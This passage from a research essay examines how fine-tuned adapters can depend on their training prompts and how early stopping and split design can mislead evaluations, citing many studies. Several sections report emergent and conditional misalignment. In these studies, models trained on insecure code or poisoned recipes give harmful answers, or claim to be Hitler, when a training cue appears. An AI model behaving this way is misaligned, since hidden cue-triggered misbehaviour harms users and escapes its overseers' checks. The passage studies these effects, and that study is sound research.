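| Random forest, bias suppressed | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

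On the original data, all three methods lose more than 0.2 when even one protein is unfamiliar. Suppressing the bias removes most of that loss, mainly by lowering the score for familiar proteins. The methods had been learning which proteins tend to interact at all, much as an adapter could learn which prompts tend to come with an injection. With the bias suppressed, scores are still 0.03 to 0.08 lower for pairs with neither protein seen than for pairs with both seen. Balancing the prompts in an injection study should likewise remove the largest reason for a gap between seen and new prompts, but some gap may remain.

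Ordinary random splits hid this weakness because both proteins were familiar in more than 99% of their test pairs. Park and Marcotte calculated that among all possible human protein pairs, both proteins are familiar in only 19.2%, one in 49.2%, and neither in 31.6%. They recommended a separate score for each class. For predictions about proteins and drugs, they recommended four scores, since either the protein or the drug could be new. These match the four cells in the table of prompts and content. The injection trials in Thompson and colleagues' test set correspond to pairs with one familiar member, so their test was already stricter than the usual practice in protein prediction.

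In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) examined two popular datasets in which most proteins appear almost exclusively in interacting pairs or almost exclusively in non-interacting ones. They calculated that a method could reach 93.25% accuracy on one dataset and 95.5% on the other by using these tendencies where they existed and guessing elsewhere. They then shuffled the interacting pairs in the training data, which kept each protein's expected number of partners but made the pairings biologically meaningless. Some methods still reached up to 97% accuracy on real test pairs. When the researchers instead trained and tested on separate groups of dissimilar proteins, every method performed at or near chance.

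There is a precedent in research on systems that translate English questions into SQL, a database query language. Researchers usually split the data by question, so that no test question appeared in training. But people can ask for the same thing in many ways, and the test questions often called for a query that the system had already learned, with a different name or number in it. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) proposed a query split, which puts all questions that share a query into the same set. Queries count as the same if they differ only in details such as names.

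To show how much the usual split could conceal, they built a baseline that cannot write a new query. It picks a query template from the training data and fills the gaps with words from the question. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on five datasets, beside that of a neural network that could write new queries and copy words from the question:

| Dataset | Template baseline, question split | Template baseline, query split | Neural network, question split | Neural network, query split |
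|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 95 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |

On Advising, a set of students' questions about courses, the baseline beat every neural system in the comparison under the question split. The baseline's scores of zero under the query split follow from its design. The neural network's scores are more informative, because its design allowed it to compose new queries, and on ATIS and GeoQuery it sometimes did. On Advising, however, in 675 of the 705 test cases under the query split, its output was wrong for the question and matched another query in the dataset, apart from the names.

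The gap between question-split and query-split scores depends on how often queries recur. Advising has about 22 questions for each distinct query. Another dataset, Academic, has 196 questions and 185 distinct queries, so splitting it by question separates most of the queries. On Academic, the neural network scored 81% on the question split and 74% on the query split, while the template baseline scored zero on both. Repetition was high in the injection study, where every test prompt also appeared 30 times in training.

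Under the question split, the wording was new and the structure of the answer was familiar, whereas the injection study had familiar wording and new content. Each split tested generalisation only along the dimension that the researchers had kept apart. They also had to decide what counts as a repeat. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) tightened the query split by also masking the parts of the database that a query mentions, so that queries with the same structure could no longer appear on both sides of the split. Prompts raise the same issue when a new pairing contains an old instruction.

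### When held-out content is the right test

A shared-prompt split can still be the right test. Thompson and colleagues wanted to know whether the adapter could recognise vectors it had not been trained on, which calls for new content with familiar prompts. Keeping the wording fixed also let them isolate the effect of the new nouns. If they had changed the prompts too and the score had dropped, they could not have told which change was responsible.

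The familiar prompts may also be the only ones that matter in practice. Thompson and colleagues set out to provide a model for other researchers to study, and those researchers can reuse the same prompts. Park and Marcotte consider an ordinary random split acceptable if someone needs predictions only for pairs of familiar proteins, provided that the report states the limitation. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues write that whether the question split is a true evaluation "depends on what we wish to evaluate." That split suits a system whose users will only ask for things the dataset already covers.

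Calling the trained behaviour introspection because of this score suggests that the model can also report on its state when the question is worded differently. That evidence belongs in the bottom row of the table, which is empty. The missing evidence also affects the study's sceptical conclusion about self-modelling, which rests on the finding that training did not improve performance on related tasks. The same result would occur if the model had learned to detect its state only under the trained wording, or to say yes indiscriminately, whether or not the untrained model has some richer ability that the adapter did not draw on. A high score on new detection prompts would have strengthened the sceptical case by ruling out dependence on wording as an explanation for the lack of transfer.

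## Do fine-tuned models learn the wording of a prompt instead of the task?

Thompson and colleagues did not test their adapters on new detection prompts, but other researchers have trained models under one set of instructions and tested them under another. They found two opposite problems. A fine-tuned model may ignore any part of the prompt that never changed during training, and so continue the trained behaviour when given different instructions. Or it may show the trained behaviour only when the prompt resembles the training prompts. Varying the prompts during training reduces both problems but does not always remove them.

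### Sokoban with renamed commands

The clearest evidence that models ignore unchanging instructions comes from *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025). In it, Lin, Sang and colleagues studied why models often fail under changed instructions after supervised fine-tuning, yet cope better after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs instead of supplying the right answers. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto marked targets.

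The researchers used a search algorithm to produce 3,981 training examples, each pairing a position on a 6 × 6 grid with the correct next move. Every prompt gave the same rules and the same four commands: up, down, left and right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these examples, then tested them on equally difficult puzzles with renamed commands. One version used the letters A to D, another used the numbers 1 to 4, and another used an arbitrary set in which an asterisk meant up and M meant right. The prompt always explained the new names.

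A model could fail this test because it can no longer solve the puzzle or because it keeps using the old commands. To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment. Its prompt tells the model to answer with numbers, but the game accepts only the old commands. A model that follows the prompt therefore fails, while one that ignores it and answers "up" can still win. The table gives the share of puzzles solved:

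| Model and training prompts | Original commands | Letters | Numbers | Arbitrary symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed prompt | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Llama, fixed prompt | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |

After training with the fixed prompt, Qwen solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles but none when the commands had new names. In the fake environment, it solved 93% of the puzzles by using the old commands, even though the prompt told it to use numbers. Memorised positions or an inability to plan under an unfamiliar prompt therefore cannot explain its failures with the new names.

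Lin and colleagues attribute this to what varied in the training data. The position of the boxes changed from one example to the next, so the model had to use it. The model could ignore the list of commands without raising its training loss, because the list never changed. Early in training, the models mostly used the new names when told to, so fine-tuning must have weakened an ability they already had.

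For the varied prompts, the researchers replaced the four commands in each training example with four random words and stated in the prompt which word meant which direction. After this training, both models solved at least 84% of the puzzles under every renaming and none in the fake environment. The training lowered Qwen's score on the original commands from 0.98 to 0.91 but barely changed Llama's.

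For each method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average over all the tests except the fake environment, so they used the renamed puzzles both to choose the model and to score it. This makes the results for varied prompts somewhat optimistic, but it cannot explain the zeros, because the fixed-prompt models were chosen the same way.

Renaming a command changes the correct answer as well as the wording of the prompt. If a researcher only rephrased the list of commands and kept the commands the same, a model that ignores the list would probably still do well. To expose this shortcut, a test needs prompts that change the correct answer.

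The varied answer words in the injection study gave some protection against this shortcut. But an adapter could memorise 20 instructions, whereas even a vocabulary of 20 words would have given Lin and colleagues 116,280 ways to name the four directions. The detection prompts also all asked the same underlying question, whether someone had injected a concept. If the Sokoban result carries over, training rewarded the adapter for using the answer words but not for using the question. The adapter would then probably give the affirmative answer to unrelated questions during an injection, an error Thompson and colleagues saw more often in their lower-rank adapters.

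### A card game with new values

The second task of Lin and colleagues was the card game that Jin and colleagues also used, in which the goal is to make 24 from four card values. With the fixed prompt, the face cards (jacks, queens and kings) again counted as 10 in training. In the tests they counted as 5 or 7, and the prompt gave the new value. In the fake environment, the prompt also gave a new value, but the scoring still used 10.

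| Model and training prompts | Face cards count as 10 | As 5 | As 7 | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed prompt | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, varied prompts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Llama, fixed prompt | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Llama, varied prompts | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0 |

Llama repeated the Sokoban pattern almost exactly, but Qwen solved about a quarter of the games under the new values and almost none in the fake environment, so it had not simply kept counting face cards as 10. Its accuracy still fell by more than half, which the old rule cannot explain. After training on the same data, Llama depended almost wholly on the old values, while Qwen hardly depended on them. A researcher who knows only that an adapter was trained with a fixed prompt cannot tell which of these happened.

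The varied prompts in this game assigned values such as 8 or 9 to all face cards, or 7, 8 and 9 to the jack, queen and king. So 7 was not entirely new in the test, but 5 was, and the models did well with both. They did badly when face cards counted as 12, or as 11, 12 and 13, never scoring above 0.10. The same models did no better when the cards themselves included numbers from 14 to 19, so the problem probably has more to do with arithmetic than with reading the instruction. When Lin and colleagues trained the models on worked-out reasoning instead of bare answers, scores with the higher face-card values rose above 0.80, even with the fixed prompt.

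Worked-out reasoning helped less with the renamed commands in Sokoban. With this reasoning and a fixed prompt, Qwen scored 0.73 when the commands were letters and 0.80 when they were numbers, but only 0.22 when they were arbitrary symbols, and Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.43. When the prompts were varied too, all of these scores rose to at least 0.95.

### An earlier case in mT5

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) described overfitting to format before these experiments, in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a Google model with 13 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, always answering "True" or "False". They then gave the model trivia questions, each with a worked example showing the kind of answer they wanted. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps,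 it also gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German. When asked to summarise a news report about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the model wrote "True".

Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation. To find out when it happens, they made a second version of the training data with the labels shuffled. The shuffled data can teach a model that the answers are "True" and "False", but not which answer goes with which sentences. They compared the gradient on the original data, g, with the gradient on the shuffled data, g_format. A gradient is the list of numbers that determines how a training step changes each weight. At the start of training,

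cos(g, g_format) ≈ 1

so the first steps changed the model in nearly the same direction whether or not the labels were right. After 400 steps the cosine had fallen to about 0.2. The model had learned the set of permitted answers first and how to choose between them later.

Based on this finding, Wang and colleagues first trained a soft prompt, a short block of adjustable numbers placed before the input, while keeping the model frozen. They then froze the soft prompt and trained the model. Since the format is learned first, most of it should end up in the soft prompt, which they removed for other tasks. The model did about as well on the trained task as with ordinary fine-tuning and lost much less of its ability on other tasks. It summarized the Hamilton report correctly, whereas mT5 before fine-tuning had named the British Grand Prix.

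The mT5 experiment is an extreme case because mT5 had no prior training in following instructions and the test changed the whole task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did have that training, but after fine-tuning with a fixed prompt, it still ignored the new names in Sokoban.

### From whole models to adapters

Lin and colleagues do not say whether they updated all the models' weights or trained an adapter. They probably fine-tuned the whole model, because they list no LoRA settings and one of their additional experiments measures how far the model's weights moved from the originals. Their explanation should also apply to adapters. When the instruction never changes, an adapter can learn to produce the right outputs without using it, just as a whole model can. But an adapter might change the original model less and so preserve more of its ability to follow instructions, an advantage Wang and colleagues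 expect from methods such as LoRA.

The additional experiment offers some indirect evidence. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for moving away from the original weights:

L = L_SFT + α‖θ − θ_ref‖²

Here L_SFT is the ordinary training loss, θ is the current weights, θ_ref is the original weights, and α is the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.05, Qwen still solved 99% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, and its score in the fake environment fell from 0.98 to 0.01. It no longer relied on the old commands, but under the new names it scored only 0.17 with letters, 0.67 with numbers and 0.12 with arbitrary symbols. The same penalty made almost no difference to Llama. Doubling the penalty raised Llama's scores under the new names to between 0.37 and 0.51 but lowered its score on the original commands by 11 percentage points.

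Keeping a model close to its original weights helped, though much less than varying the prompts. This method is only loosely comparable to LoRA, because a low rank limits the directions in which each weight matrix can change but not how far it can move. Lin and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities, but two rows of those Sokoban results are identical for Qwen and Llama. That looks like a copying error, so these results are unreliable.

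### Training on many phrasings

To help an adapter handle new phrasings, a researcher can vary the phrasing in training. In *PAFT*, Wei, Ou and colleagues (2025) generate a set of synthetic prompts for a task, then draw from it throughout training. They tested the method on question answering, mathematical reasoning and tool use, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On prompts not used in training, accuracy was 7% higher than with standard methods, for a similar amount of training.

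This gain is far smaller than the one in Sokoban, probably because Wei and colleagues studied minor changes in phrasing that don't change the correct answer. A model can ignore these changes without doing worse, and a general-purpose model can already handle many ways of asking for the same thing. In Sokoban with renamed commands, however, a model that ignores the prompt always fails.

A gain of 7% still matters when comparing two methods that differ by a few points. It is also a more realistic guide than the Sokoban result to what to expect when a researcher rewords a question without changing its meaning. A detection adapter might well lose only a little accuracy on a paraphrase of a training prompt but far more on a prompt with new answer words.

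### Traits that appear only under the training prompt

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model never learned a trait, when the model learned it under one prompt and may not show it under another. This problem has come up in work on inoculation prompting, a technique for training on data that show a wanted trait together with an unwanted one. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave the instruction out when they test the model. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the added instruction was "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction at test time, the model still wrote in capitals, but in English.

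One explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less. But the test prompt also differs from the training prompts, and that difference alone could keep the trait from appearing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation, where the model expresses a trait much more strongly when the prompt contains some pattern from the training prompts than under a range of prompts without it.

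Researchers tested whether a change of prompt alone can make a trait fade by replacing the inoculation instruction with irrelevant sentences, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." Such a sentence cannot explain why the answers are in French or contain bad medical advice, so if a trait learned with it fades when it is removed, the change of prompt must be responsible. In experiments that taught a Qwen model two traits at once, such as answering in French and being playful, irrelevant sentences partly or fully suppressed some of the traits. When the researchers tested these models with no added text, both traits disappeared. Even switching from Qwen's default system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) to "You are a helpful assistant" weakened the effects of some kinds of training.

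Riché and Warncke also tried replacing the single inoculation instruction with thousands of rephrasings. In several experiments this restored much of the wanted trait, but it usually restored some of the unwanted one too. Irrelevant sentences did not always suppress traits. When Riché and Warncke taught a model to answer in Spanish and in capitals, such sentences suppressed neither trait and even helped both to generalise. Each of their data points comes from one training run, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence.

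Conditionalisation explains only part of the effect of inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares instructions that ask for the unwanted trait with placebo prompts that do not. The real instructions reduced misbehaviour more than the placebos did, and some of the protection remained even when the test included the instruction. Riché and Warncke likewise believe that inoculation is the technique's main effect when it works well.

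The same mistake can be dangerous when the hidden trait is harmful. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, sometimes give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three proposed ways to prevent it: mixing the bad data with benign data, training on benign data afterwards, and adding prompt text that makes the behaviour seem acceptable. The paper tested each model on a set of open-ended questions, first in their usual form and then with a cue from the training data.

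In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. When a user complained of being bored on a road trip, none of the model's answers were misaligned. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. For the models trained on insecure code, one cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a piece of text in Python, a programming language. Another was a remark that the user was preparing materials for a class, since in that training set the users had asked for insecure code for legitimate purposes such as teaching. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

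| Training data | Model | Usual questions | With a training cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, requested for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cues alone did not cause the misaligned answers. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave none under the Python prompt, and models trained on secure code gave almost none under the classroom prompt. But the size of the effect varies greatly. It was very small after 10,000 ordinary chats, and the classroom prompt had hardly any effect (0.3%) on GPT-4o after the same training as GPT-4.1.

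Varying the wording of training prompts does not always stop a model from tying its behaviour to their shared theme. In the training set where users requested code for legitimate purposes, they phrased their requests in many ways and gave different reasons, but GPT-4.1's misbehaviour remained tied to the theme of legitimate use. The 20 explanations in the injection study likewise describe one scenario in different words. Testing the adapter on a new explanation of that scenario would show whether it depends on particular phrases, but not whether it depends on the scenario.

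It can be hard to guess which prompts will act as cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. When asked their names without a system prompt, seven of the ten models trained this way claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without the added prompt. With the training prompt restored, the figure was close to 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". For a second inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back.

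Similar wording is therefore an imperfect guide to how similar two prompts are to a model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if they produced activations similar to those of the training prompt. Two prompts with few words in common can produce similar activations, so a prompt that looks new to a researcher may still be close to the training prompt in its effect on the model.

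Adapters can tie behaviour to a prompt too. Dubiński and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and accurate answers to everything else. When that prompt was present, 18.4% of the model's answers to the open-ended questions, which were not trivia, were misaligned. The figure fell to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. A test without the training prompt could easily have missed this broader misalignment.

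A fixed prompt makes one model apply its training too widely and another too narrowly. A plausible explanation is that the test prompts differed in how closely they resembled the training prompts. The renamed Sokoban prompts changed only the command names, so they were still similar enough to trigger the trained behaviour. Riché and Warncke removed the distinctive text, and the model largely went back to its earlier behaviour. A low score on a new prompt is therefore ambiguous until the researcher compares it with the score on a familiar prompt and checks the model's answers.

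### Could the scoring be at fault?

Some researchers think models are less sensitive to wording than the literature suggests. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Automatic scorers often look for an answer in one particular form, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of options. If a new prompt leads the model to express a correct answer differently, such a scorer marks it wrong.

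Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the automatic scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and the choice of scorer made little difference.

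This is a serious objection to studies that score answers by their form, but it doesn't undermine the main results here. In Sokoban, a lenient judge might accept "up" where the prompt asked for "1", because the model had found the right move. The fake environment applies this lenient rule, and results there confirm that the fixed-prompt models could still solve the puzzles. But the prompt had told them to use other commands, and the finding is that they didn't. In the card game, Llama's answers are wrong even under lenient scoring, because they count a king as 10 when kings count as 5. A lenient judge would also have to reject "True" as a summary of a motor race. Dubiński and colleagues already used language models as judges, so rigid matching cannot explain their results either.

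The objection is stronger against the 7% gain from Wei and colleagues. Training on varied prompts might make a model format its answers more consistently, which a strict scorer would count as higher accuracy. The same problem could arise with new prompts in an injection study. Gemma without an adapter often wrote paragraphs when Thompson and colleagues asked for one word, so a scorer that looked only for "yes" or "no" could record a change in answer style as a loss of detection.

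The data of Hua and colleagues also show that average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. All seven models were general-purpose systems trained on many kinds of instruction. Fine-tuning on a single prompt lacks that variety, so a model that handles new wording well before fine-tuning may handle it less well with an adapter attached.

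## What does early stopping select when validation repeats the training prompts?

An adapter's dependence on its training wording can grow or shrink during a run, so it is affected by when training stops and which checkpoint the researcher keeps. With early stopping, both choices are usually based on validation loss, which in a shared-prompt split is measured only on the training prompts. Two runs with the same validation losses therefore stop at the same step, even if only one of the adapters handles new wording well.

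### A decision based on one number

Suppose a shortcut gives the correct answer a probability of 99.95% on every familiar prompt. The loss on that answer is −ln 0.9995, or about 0.0005. Even if the adapter then learned the intended ability perfectly, its loss could fall by only another 0.0005, less than the minimum improvement of 0.001 that Thompson and colleagues required. No later evaluation can count as an improvement, so with their settings training ends 400 steps after the last evaluation that did, whether or not the adapter has learned the intended ability.

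Early stopping limits which checkpoints exist, and a researcher who keeps the one with the lowest validation loss may never test the others. It does not create the shortcut. The training loss is computed on the same prompts and is usually about as low as the validation loss, so a longer run would push the adapter only weakly towards a different rule. The table gives two invented adapters with the same validation losses as the example run in the first section. The researcher never measures the values in the last two columns.

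| Step | Validation loss, both adapters | Accuracy on new prompts, adapter A | Accuracy on new prompts, adapter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3000 | 55% | 70% |
| 200 | 0.0500 | 60% | 82% |
| 300 | 0.0495 | 66% | 78% |
| 400 | 0.0494 | 72% | 73% |
| 500 | 0.0493 | 78% | 69% |
| 600 | 0.0492 | 84% | 66% |

Both runs end at step 600, and in both the last checkpoint has the lowest loss, so the researcher keeps it. Adapter A was still improving on new prompts when training ended, but adapter B did best on them at step 200, and its final checkpoint is 16 points worse than that one.

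### Answers made mostly of fixed tokens

The validation loss can also mislead because it is an average over tokens. Suppose every answer has ten tokens. The first nine are always "I detect an injected thought about the concept of", and the tenth is the concept. At an early evaluation, each fixed token has a loss of 1 and the concept has a loss of 6. Later the fixed tokens have a loss of 0 and the concept has a loss of 5. The average goes from

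(9 × 1 + 6) / 10 = 1.5

to

(9 × 0 + 5) / 10 = 0.5

The validation loss has fallen by two-thirds, and nine-tenths of that drop comes from the fixed tokens. The adapter now gets at least 90% of tokens right. But a loss of 5 means a probability of about 0.7% (e⁻⁵), so the adapter has hardly begun to learn the concept.

Suppose the loss on the concept falls by 0.009 at each further evaluation. The average then falls by 0.0009, just under the threshold of 0.001. Whether training continues depends on which earlier value the software uses for comparison. If it uses the lowest value so far, none of these decreases counts, and a patience of 4 ends the run after four evaluations. At that pace, the adapter would have needed about 480 evaluations to give the right concept a probability of 50%. If the software uses the value at the last counted improvement, two decreases add up to 0.0018 and training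 continues. The run would then end only if the loss on the concept fell by no more than 0.0025 per evaluation.

Models tend to learn the fixed part of an answer first, as Wang and colleagues found with mT5. In the card game, Jin and colleagues tracked the loss on the format of Llama's answers separately and found that it had levelled off by checkpoint 50 of 1,100. Accuracy at the game kept improving long after that.

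Token averaging probably mattered little in the injection study, where the answers were single words. If the loss covered one answer word and an end marker, averaging would only halve any gain on the word. Averaging is more of a problem with longer answers. A researcher can avoid it by computing the validation loss on the content tokens alone, but if the validation prompts repeat the training prompts, that loss still doesn't measure how well the adapter handles new wording.

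### Stopping too early

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) found that early stopping had made a common type of language model look much worse at generalising than it was. One of the datasets it used was COGS, in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The validation sentences come from the same distribution as the training sentences, while the main test uses sentences that differ from them systematically. The original COGS experiments evaluated the model every 500 steps with a patience of 5, and the reported test accuracy was 35%. Disabling early stopping in the same code raised accuracy to 65%. With some further changes, such as a constant learning rate and a different scaling of the model's inputs, it reached 81% after 50,000 steps.

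Any reasonable model scores nearly 100% on the validation set, so validation accuracy can't show which models will do better on the test set. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the inputs, and all three reached 100% on validation but 62%, 78% and 80% on the test set. The original setup with early stopping also depended heavily on the random seed. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 reduced the final test accuracy to 2.5%.

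These results come from models trained from scratch, and the test varied the structure of sentences, not the wording of an instruction. COGS also has no validation set for the harder sentences, so Csordás and colleagues had to compare their settings on the test set, which makes the 81% somewhat optimistic. The rise from 35% to 65% is cleaner evidence because they changed only the stopping rule. It suggests that a model can keep learning something general long after its validation accuracy has reached the ceiling, even though little training signal remains.

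Fine-tuned language models can also look worse partway through training than at the end. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in programming and science and had become worse at following instructions. The researchers then trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. On several tests outside mathematics, scores dipped and then rose above the original model's. By the end, accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions.

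Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 training steps of the same size. The model scored 59.9% on GPQA Diamond after eight passes through about 2,500 problems, and 46.8% after a single pass through 20,000. With the number of steps held equal, repeating examples helped the model more than seeing new ones, at least with solutions this long and difficult.

Ren and colleagues compared short and long training but did not test a stopping rule. Mathematics scores rose early, so the validation loss on mathematics was probably still falling during much of the dip, and early stopping might not have ended the run there. Stopping before the recovery is a greater risk when the training task is easy. The injection adapters reached their last counted improvement within one epoch. If their accuracy on new prompts dipped and recovered in the same way, training could have ended before the recovery.

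Longer training does not always help either. When Ren and colleagues trained for 16 epochs with a high learning rate that never decreased, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics. Another model, InternLM2.5-20B, scored 51.1% on following instructions before training and 46.9% after the standard eight epochs.

### Stopping too late

In the card game, where accuracy under changed card values peaked early while the ordinary loss kept falling, the opposite mistake is possible. Jin and colleagues found the peak at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and at checkpoint 120 of 800 for Qwen. The table gives results from another of their runs:

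| Checkpoint | Games solved under the training rule | Games solved under changed values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| 400 | 37.6% | 11.5% |
| 800 | 64.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,200 | 76.1% | 4.7% |

Each test had 234 games, so the last column falls from 38 games solved to 11. In a separate run with Qwen, the decline was less regular: the model solved 46 of the changed games at checkpoint 100, 28 at checkpoint 900, 42 at checkpoint 1,300 and 30 at checkpoint 1,600. With scores this noisy, the exact position of a peak is uncertain. Picking the best of many checkpoints by its test score also makes the peak look higher than it is.

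Jin and colleagues found that the loss on the changed games began to rise at about checkpoint 50, although accuracy kept improving until checkpoint 140. They explain that the model answers in two parts, first writing the value of each card and then giving an equation. After checkpoint 50, the model increasingly wrote 10 for a king that now counted as 13, and the loss on those tokens became very large. But its arithmetic was improving, so it solved more of the games in which it had read the cards correctly. Early stopping based on the ordinary loss would have ended training too late, while using the loss on the changed games would have ended it too early.

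Csordás and colleagues found the same conflict on COGS and another dataset, where both loss and accuracy on the harder examples rose during training. The loss on wrong answers rose more than the loss on correct answers fell. In an invented example, a model first gets 40 of 100 questions right with a loss of 0.5 each and 60 wrong with a loss of 1.5 each, for an average of 1.1. Later it gets 60 right with a loss of 0.05 each and 40 wrong with a loss of 5 each, for an average of 2.03. It answers more questions correctly but is much more confident when it is wrong. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by accuracy rather than loss, even when a suitable validation set exists.

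Ren and colleagues found a dip followed by a recovery, while Jin and colleagues found a peak followed by a decline. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes a similar conflict and suggests that the choice of test tasks may explain it. Model strength may be another reason. Jin and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen models, with 7 billion and 3 billion weights, on worked mathematics and tested them on general benchmarks, much as Ren and colleagues did. Both models' average scores were highest before fine-tuning. The smaller model's score for following instructions fell from 54.2% to 39.4% and never recovered. Ren and colleagues likewise found that weaker models gained little from the same data or got worse. No fixed number of steps or epochs is therefore safe for every model. Researchers have to test several checkpoints on the kind of prompt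 that matters to know which pattern an adapter follows.

### Side effects that appear after the task

The validation loss also does not measure behaviour unrelated to the trained task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied when emergent misalignment appears during training. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took about 40 steps, and compared them with adapters trained on secure code. At intervals, they measured how well each model had learned to write insecure code. They also had it complete 240 unrelated sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

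Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds that Schreiber and Goldstein tried, and three others did so with one. In these seven runs, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, and at least 75%, by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was at step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the task.

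Schreiber and Goldstein call their remedy early stopping, but they found the safe checkpoints by testing each one for misalignment. The usual rule, which stops on validation loss, could easily have missed them. For instance, if the coding loss had made its last counted improvement at step 8, a patience of 4 with an evaluation every five steps would have ended training at step 28, long after DeepSeek-V3.1 had become misaligned.

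A checkpoint counts as safe here if its 720 answers did not differ significantly in alignment from those of the model trained on secure code, so a small difference remains possible. The misaligned behaviour may also be present but hidden. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Dubiński and colleagues found similar conditional misalignment, in which a cue brought back behaviour that standard questions did not reveal.

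Side effects of fine-tuning can appear early. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and was still aligned. They think this happened because medical advice is much closer than code to their test's questions about harm and safety. An adapter's dependence on its training prompts could likewise develop alongside the trained ability or only afterwards, and stopping earlier would help only if it developed afterwards.

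### What fast convergence can mean

A validation loss that falls quickly and then levels off could mean either that the model already had the ability or that it learned an easy shortcut. In both cases, part of the drop comes from the model learning the format of the answer.

In a balanced detection task, if the loss on the answer word falls quickly to the chance level of about 0.69 and stays there, the adapter has learned only which words are allowed. A much lower loss means it is using the injected vector, though perhaps only after prompts it saw in training.

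Training speed would be more informative with a baseline. A researcher could train a second adapter on the suspected shortcut, for example by rewarding it for answering yes to every question during an injection, and count the steps it needs. If the shortcut took much longer to learn than the detection task, it would be a less likely explanation for fast convergence. Speed would not help distinguish the two explanations if both were learned equally fast.

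### Choosing a checkpoint with new prompts

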